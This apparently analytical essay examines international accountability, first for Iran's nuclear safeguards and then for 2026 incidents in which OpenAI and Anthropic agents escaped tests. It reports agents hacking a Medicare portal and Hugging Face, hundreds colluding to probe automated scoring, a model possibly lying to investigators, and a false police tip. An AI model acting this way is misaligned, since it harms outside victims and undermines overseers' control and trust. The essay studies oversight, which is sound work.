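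The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. The day before, the IAEA had told its members about regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of its most highly enriched uranium (Newsmax, *IAEA Report*, 2026). Inspectors had never seen a fourth enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to lead to peace. Donald Trump said Iran had agreed to inspections, but an Iranian official said none were planned (Shalvey, *IAEA visits to Iran have not been planned, Iranian official says*, 2026).

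On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An American diplomat replied that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout the war. Iran has a point about the danger to inspectors, but that does not explain why it has also failed to send the agency a written account of where the uranium is.

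Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month. In November the agency again reported that it could not rule out that someone had diverted the material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By early December it had gone nearly eighteen months without checking a stock it is supposed to check every month. In late November, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said the IAEA must condemn the attacks before it could demand to inspect the sites, according to JNS's *Iran*.

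### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

UN sanctions had already returned by another route. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* describes the "snapback" in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. If any participant in the deal notified the Council of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not veto the return of sanctions. The same kind of reversed default takes names off the UN's terrorism list. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

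Russia and China say the return of the sanctions was unlawful, arguing among other things that the United States broke the deal first and that the European governments also failed to keep it. They could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct the work of applying them. The committee in charge did not meet in its first year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In late September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for the extension, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΑ*.

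The sanctions formally remain in force, and governments that accept them can apply them without the committee. France suggested that states set up their own monitoring team, as a group of states did for North Korea after Russia vetoed a similar panel in 2024.

Russia and China still had to explain their veto, because since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of every veto to debate it. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that China's representative blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and the attacks on Iran. Other delegates criticised the veto, but the Assembly could not overturn it.

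### Why the bombing was not a sanction

Safeguards have the accepted standards and the recognised judge that Grant and Keohane require, because Iran agreed to the rules and the Board had the authority to decide whether it had broken them. The Board's resolution gave Iran a list of things to put right and supported a negotiated solution. Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, attacked the next day, before Iran could have done much about the list. The Board had not asked for an attack, and the Security Council had not authorised one.

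The attacks also had little to do with the breach. The Board's finding mainly concerned old, undeclared material, but the bombs fell largely on declared plants that inspectors had been visiting. Israel and the United States objected to Iran having any ability to enrich uranium, so even full answers about the old sites might not have prevented the attacks.

The attacks wrecked Iran's three enrichment plants, which twenty years of resolutions had not achieved. That matters if the aim is to slow a weapons programme. But Iran may still have much of the uranium, and the agency knows much less about it than before. Bombing also gives a government a reason to keep its inventory secret, because an attacker could use an honest declaration to choose targets.

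The IAEA did not cause the war by publishing its findings, since Israel could hardly have planned so large an operation in the day after the vote. But inspectors cannot control how others use their findings. Just before the second war, Reuters reported that Washington could cite the agency's latest report to argue that Iran was hiding something.

### Whether inspection deters on its own

Under the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members, safeguards should deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". On this view, inspection works before anyone has to be punished. A government that takes declared uranium is likely to be caught before it has a bomb to protect itself, so one that wants a bomb must build secret plants, which costs more and takes longer. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran all relied heavily on undeclared work, which suggests that checks on declared material had closed the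 easiest route. But most NPT members have probably never wanted a bomb, so we can learn little from their compliance about what inspectors deter.

The American strategist Fred Iklé made the opposing case in a 1961 essay, *After Detection—What?* He argued that a government considering a violation cares about what will happen after others find out, and that the others may do very little. They may doubt the evidence, or decide that a response would be too expensive or dangerous. But in the 1980s Taiwan gave up work that could have led to a nuclear bomb after a scientist told the United States about it. Taiwan relied on American protection, so the United States could make it stop without the Security Council.

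The IAEA Board's two referrals of Iran to the Security Council come close to testing these views. In 2006 Russia and China allowed the Council to impose sanctions, and in 2026 nobody expected them to. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the second referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The Board had at least as much reason for concern the second time, but relations among the Council's permanent members were far worse. Iklé's view explains this difference better than the idea that detection deters by itself.

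Consequences can also come from suppliers, not only from great powers. The main exporters of nuclear technology generally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A government that wants nuclear electricity therefore has good reason to satisfy the inspectors even if the Council is deadlocked. This incentive is weak for a government willing to do without foreign suppliers, as North Korea was.

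Such a government can also leave the treaty by giving three months' notice. Iran was still a member in late November 2026, but its parliament had drafted withdrawal bills in case the leadership decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Leaving would end Iran's duty under the treaty to admit inspectors, who already cannot reach the sites where most of the uranium is thought to be.

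## AI incidents across borders and the national law that answers them

No treaty lets inspectors into AI companies the way the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them into nuclear plants, so when AI systems broke into other people's computers in 2026, outsiders depended heavily on what the developers chose to tell them. Most of these systems were agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were usually testing or training them at the time. Some of the victims were in other countries, whose governments had no say over the tests.

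### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

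The agent retrieved both public and non-public data but did little harm. The portal holds aggregate statistics, not medical histories or bank details, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

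OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia noticed the email the next afternoon and then spent days checking the claim. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

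OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That might justify a delay of a few days, but not four weeks. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, when the company's security team had already recorded the breach.

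### What Australia could demand, and what it got

Australia had no clear right to a report of the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Without the email, the breach might never have become known.

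An Australian Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026), but an Australian committee has no practical way to compel someone in California to attend. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different committee's hearing in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the company's response "not good enough" and agreed that it should have told Services Australia much sooner. Kwon also said that OpenAI knew of no further incidents on Australian websites. The committee could challenge that answer but had no access to OpenAI's records to check it.

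Albanese called the incident unacceptable, and government agencies carried out a "rapid review" of the government's own arrangements for handling AI-driven cyber incidents. The government published the review's 18 recommendations in November but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If the review reached a conclusion about OpenAI's conduct, the public hasn't seen it.

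Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, so a criminal court was the obvious place to seek a penalty. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. But the federal police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government, as the victim, could have reported one.

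A prosecution might have failed anyway, because hacking laws usually require intent. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins made this point about OpenAI's later break-in at Hugging Face, saying that the crime is to hack a website knowingly. If nobody at OpenAI wanted the agent to enter the portal, prosecutors can't point to a person who intended the break-in.

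Australia's options abroad were poor too. American courts generally let friendly foreign governments sue, but a claim over aggregate statistics would hardly have covered its legal costs. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case against OpenAI, and the United States no longer accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. Even with American consent, Australia would have to show that the US government had breached a duty of its own, because a state is not automatically responsible for a private company's actions.

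Australia therefore obtained an apology, some technical information, a promise to report sooner and a strong political case for new law. The government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

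Some of these commitments are weaker than they appear. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations, but under the one on incident reports it need only "consider" making them mandatory, and the one on criminal law is worded the same way. It does seem to intend more than the minimum, since it has announced the regulator and expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027. The European Commission found it similarly easy to accept the Ombudsman's proposals about future legislation.

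Australia's power to enforce such a law would come from its market. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of data centre approvals after the breach. A company that wants to build and sell in Australia has a reason to pay an Australian fine, even if it runs its tests elsewhere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped them. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised, on 20 July, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July.

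The agents had gained access to dozens of servers, copied a limited amount of private data, and used accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its internal teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood the significance of those signs.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Executives at other AI companies also wanted more details, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI published a technical report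 on 26 August. This pressure looks like Grant and Keohane's peer and reputational accountability, and it worked fairly well for a victim with a large following in the same industry.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their work resembled an ombudsman's, but they had no legal right to OpenAI's files and saw only what the company agreed to show them.

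*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. The investigators could answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added, about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. They could not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The agreed period ended on 13 July, although the agents continued compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

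The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR had recently said a full investigation would need: the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. The investigators at OpenAI received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and the agreement excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

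The investigators' access improved during the work. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because their drafts showed where the data had gaps.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said the models were so focused on passing a test that they broke in to get the solutions. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scoring worked. Around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The difference matters for prevention because a company that accepted OpenAI's earlier explanation might only hide the solutions better.

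But the investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its dependence on future invitations seems a more serious problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. An ombudsman with a legal right to see the files would have less reason to worry about being invited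 back.

METR's remit did not cover remedies, so it made no recommendations to OpenAI. OpenAI nevertheless paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning in many more tests, and staff who receive the most severe alerts should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI announced these measures on the day METR published its report, so publication cannot have caused them, though the drafts may have influenced them. METR had no mandate to check whether the measures work.

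### How long victims waited

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic said it found incidents going back to April. By September it had searched 481 million transcripts, and it reported that its models had attacked a real company's website and other outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic attributed this to a mistake that had left the tests connected to the internet, and said it had notified everyone affected.

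On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, some on the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. It considered the practical effects minimal. In one case, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while practising on randomly chosen web pages. The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

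| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would shorten only the second delay. In the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and at most 11 to report it, such a deadline might have made almost no difference.

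A deadline of that kind could even reward a company for not looking for incidents. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and the company was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for more cases. A rival that searched less would have fewer incidents to report and might look safer. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, which should help, but a law would also have to require them to monitor their agents.

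The law must also cover incidents that do little damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. None of the incidents in the table seems to have hurt anyone, yet OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The Australian recommendation is broader and would include misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer or user did not intend.

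Outsiders occasionally find incidents. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been sharing answers to a research task. The people who found the posts could read all of them but not the agents' private reasoning, so they had to guess some of the causes. As with CFC-11, outsiders could find the evidence because it had ended up in a public place. An agent that breaks into a private server may leave traces only in the victim's and the developer's records.

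### Who can impose a consequence

The US government has direct authority over both companies. On the day of Anthropic's October disclosure, officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic had reported its cases to the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI safety. If "affected parties" includes foreigners, the requirement could give an agency like Services Australia earlier warning than it got in September, though enforcement would still depend on the US government.

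California went further by suing OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it cannot opt out of California's jurisdiction.

The suit also avoids the difficulty about intent, because it concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen. If the state wins, the remedy could benefit people far from California, since better test safeguards would protect everyone the developer's agents might reach. But the case had barely begun by early December, and OpenAI could settle before a court rules on how much protection a developer owes to outsiders.

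The European Union can act because the companies sell their models there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The power to evaluate may matter more than the fine, because it could let officials examine a model without waiting for the provider to invite them.

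By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations would concern agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could make a good case that this covers the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which it built for internal research and never meant to release. An absolute exemption would be odd, though, because companies often test models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, and the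 rules would not cover those tests.

The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the companies could reply that they meant to keep their agents in closed environments. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's incidents involved Claude models that it has released. The Commission could argue that how a provider tests such models bears on whether it manages the risks of the versions it sells. That argument seems stronger for these models than for a model that was never released, but no court has settled the point.

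### Governments with something to lose

The governments with the most power over AI developers also have the most to lose by using that power. The United States gets much of the money, jobs and military advantage that its AI companies produce, while other countries bear part of the harm. The US government has criticised Australia's rules for American technology firms, such as the ban on social media for children under 16, and it could also criticise a large fine for OpenAI.

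Host governments are sometimes strict with their own AI companies. California sued a company that brings it a lot of business, and the White House imposed its notification rule on firms it wants to succeed. But American victims were prominent in both cases. Hugging Face is an American company, and the White House announced its rule on the day Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused American government websites. The Medicare breach had become public two weeks earlier. Other incidents had accumulated by then, so the timing proves little, but a foreign government would be unwise to assume that it would get the same attention.

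Australia also has more leverage than most victims. It has a rich market, a parliament that OpenAI considered important enough to send someone from the United States, and a prime minister who could complain to Altman directly. The moderators of the German-language wiki just had to delete the agents' posts. The European Commission might take an interest, since the site appears to run from Austria, but a fine would not compensate the moderators. If the same thing happened to a small website in Kenya, its owner would probably have to rely on surrogate accountability, from an American or European authority that happened to be pursuing the same company for its own reasons.

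## International AI bodies and commitments as they stand

A website owner in that position could not complain to an international AI body either. Several bodies and schemes exist, but none hears cases from people harmed by an AI system, and most rest on non-binding documents. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 AI documents that European and international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. Most were guidelines or recommendations, which the researchers think has limited the documents' practical effect.

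### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates, and must disclose any conflicts of interest. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they are to publish one report a year assessing existing research, and shorter briefs when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Panel may not deal with military uses of AI.

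The Panel has no power to demand documents, call witnesses or rule on anyone's conduct, so neither governments nor companies have to answer to it. Its scientists do have to account to governments for their own work, since the Panel's chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear what governments think.

The United States opposed even this limited body. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. A Panel with the power to summon American companies would surely have met more resistance. The Assembly could not have created such a panel on its own, because its resolutions generally do not bind states, let alone companies.

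In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

The report mostly avoids judging particular companies. In one example, researchers found that a platform had shown test accounts far more content supporting one presidential candidate than supporting a rival. The report does not name the platform, and notes that the platform disputed the findings.

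The Panel was bolder in September, when it published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* names both Hugging Face and OpenAI and draws on their disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief therefore has many of the same gaps as METR's evidence, including the lack of access to the main model, and the Panel had no right to ask OpenAI for more evidence.

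According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This assessment comes close to a judgement on OpenAI's conduct. But the brief made no recommendations, and OpenAI did not have to reply. It only described methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might consider.

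On the day the brief came out, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Finland and Norway led the work on the declaration. The brief is very unlikely to have caused a declaration adopted the same day, but it gave those governments a shared account of the incident to cite.

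A scientific body has good reasons not to issue verdicts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, like the AI Panel, avoids prescribing policy, yet governments still go through the summaries of its reports line by line before approving them. The AI Panel is freer because its findings need no approval from the UN, but it might lose that freedom if an unfavorable finding could make a company lose its market. Governments pressed the World Bank over *Doing Business* when its rankings began to matter to them.

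The Panel's funding and future are less secure than its editorial freedom. The resolution directs the UN to support the Panel from existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, including from companies, as long as the contributions are made public. An AI developer could therefore help fund the body that studies it. The Assembly may decide in September 2027 whether the Panel should continue in its present form.

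### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries.

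Accountability is on the Dialogue's official list of topics, but participants do not have to account for their actions there. Governments can make statements about AI in general without reporting on their own conduct or on the companies they regulate, which is less than even the Universal Periodic Review requires of them.

The meeting also produced no standard that anyone could break. Its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary that identified four areas of convergence, all general enough that a developer whose agents had broken into a foreign government's website could endorse them. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four: AI has both promise and wide-ranging implications, countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone.

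Governments disagree about what a stricter standard should contain. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, compares their written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while Japan's statement and that of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the article, governments are more likely to make commitments about access to AI technology. Such commitments would do little for the victims of an incident, but governments could at least check at a later meeting whether a country had received the computing power or training that others had promised it.

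South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that their job is harder than their predecessors'. They must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

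The first chairs reported that governments still differed over the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that letting every country take part makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

### The Council of Europe's convention

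The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention would be the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force.

Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If the other four came before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

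The treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires governments to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, and to give people an effective way to complain to a national authority when an AI system has violated their rights. They must also set up independent domestic oversight. The treaty is much less specific about how strict any of this has to be.

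The treaty's duties are firmest for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also "address" the risks from other companies, but each can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. While the treaty was still a draft, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted this unequal treatment but hoped that reporting and peer pressure would bring improvements over time.

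The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Medicare breach shows how hard that condition would be to apply. The agent reached only statistics, which arguably threatened nobody's privacy, but the condition also covers harm that a test could have caused, and an agent that can break into a health agency's computers might have found patient records instead.

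No international court or committee would have authority to settle that argument. The treaty creates a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the governments that have joined. Each government must send the Conference a report within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference can discuss the reports, hold public hearings, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help governments settle disputes amicably. The treaty does not empower it to declare a government in breach or impose a penalty. If the treaty entered into force in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029.

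This resembles the Paris Agreement's system but lacks even a committee that can publish a finding when a report is missing. The strongest accountability would come from within each country, where a national authority might have the power to investigate and fine companies. People in countries that stay out would gain little from the treaty, unless the company that harmed them was based in a member country with strict regulation.

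### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

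The promise is serious because it could require a company to give up a product that its rivals go on to sell. But each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it. The commitments also created no body to receive the frameworks or check whether companies follow them, so outsiders took on the job.

METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, none from a Chinese company. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, then scored all 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent, so most companies could have improved a lot by adopting their rivals' practices.

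The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades companies on safety more generally. In December 2025, none of the eight companies it assessed scored above a C+ overall or above a D for their plans to control AI that surpasses humans. Stelling and colleagues used a different method and were hardly more generous, which suggests that the institute's campaigning doesn't fully explain its low grades.

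Both scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish, so neither can show reliably whether staff follow the rules under pressure. OpenAI had a framework in 2026 when one of its teams saw the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the framework had scored well, outsiders would have learned little about whether the right managers would hear of those signs.

There is also nobody to settle disputes over whether a company has kept its commitments. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and it published the model's safety information about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring. Both sides could cite the text, which requires companies to be open about their safety work but sets no deadline for each model.

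A company can also change its framework. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This form of reciprocity is worrying because a retaliatory tariff penalizes the country that cheated, while a developer that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's carelessness places much of the risk on everyone else.

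### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima Process. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models for risks and reporting on their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

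The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered reports from 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies. The reports vary greatly in detail, and the OECD does not audit them. The OECD found that large technology companies tended to describe more advanced practices than smaller organisations, which could mean that the large companies manage risks better or that they have more people to write reports.

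A shared questionnaire can still make evasive answers more obvious than 20 separate press releases would, because readers can compare how companies answered the same question. But most of the questions concern general practice, so a company could truthfully describe how it tests its agents without mentioning that one had recently escaped from a test. Bovens would call this transparency rather than accountability, since the companies don't have to report and no forum can follow up on what they write.

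A system for sharing information about incidents would fill part of this gap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that incident sharing was among the main topics of the G7's AI discussions in 2026. The information would be more useful if it reached the countries where the victims live, many of which are not in the G7.

### The network of government testing institutes

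Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, and in November 2024 these formed an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join. The network has since changed its name to put more emphasis on the science of measurement and less on safety.

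Unlike the other arrangements, the institutes can check a developer's claims about a model by giving the model a dangerous task and seeing what it does. Britain's institute has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and has sometimes found weaknesses that the companies then fixed. It cannot require access or block a release.

The network mostly works on methods. In joint exercises, institutes have run the same tests on a model in different languages and compared their results to learn how to test reliably, not to grade the models. This work is slow, but it matters because a judgement is easy to dismiss if another competent laboratory would have reached a different one.

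The testers still depend on the companies. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the UN Panel's July finding that safety tools often rely on the limited test data that developers disclose. Australia belongs to the network with the United States, but membership did not help it much in the Medicare case, and it still heard about the breach from OpenAI.

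### Which steps each arrangement supplies

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who can question them | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Nobody has to | The Panel, but nobody has to reply | The Panel, through scientific findings | Nothing is required |
| Global Dialogue | Governments and others, if they wish | Other participants, informally | Nobody | Nothing is required |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Governments that have joined | The Conference of the Parties | Nobody internationally; national authorities may | Recommendations, and remedies under national law |
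| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Journalists and NGOs, with no right to a reply | NGOs, unofficially | Damage to reputation |
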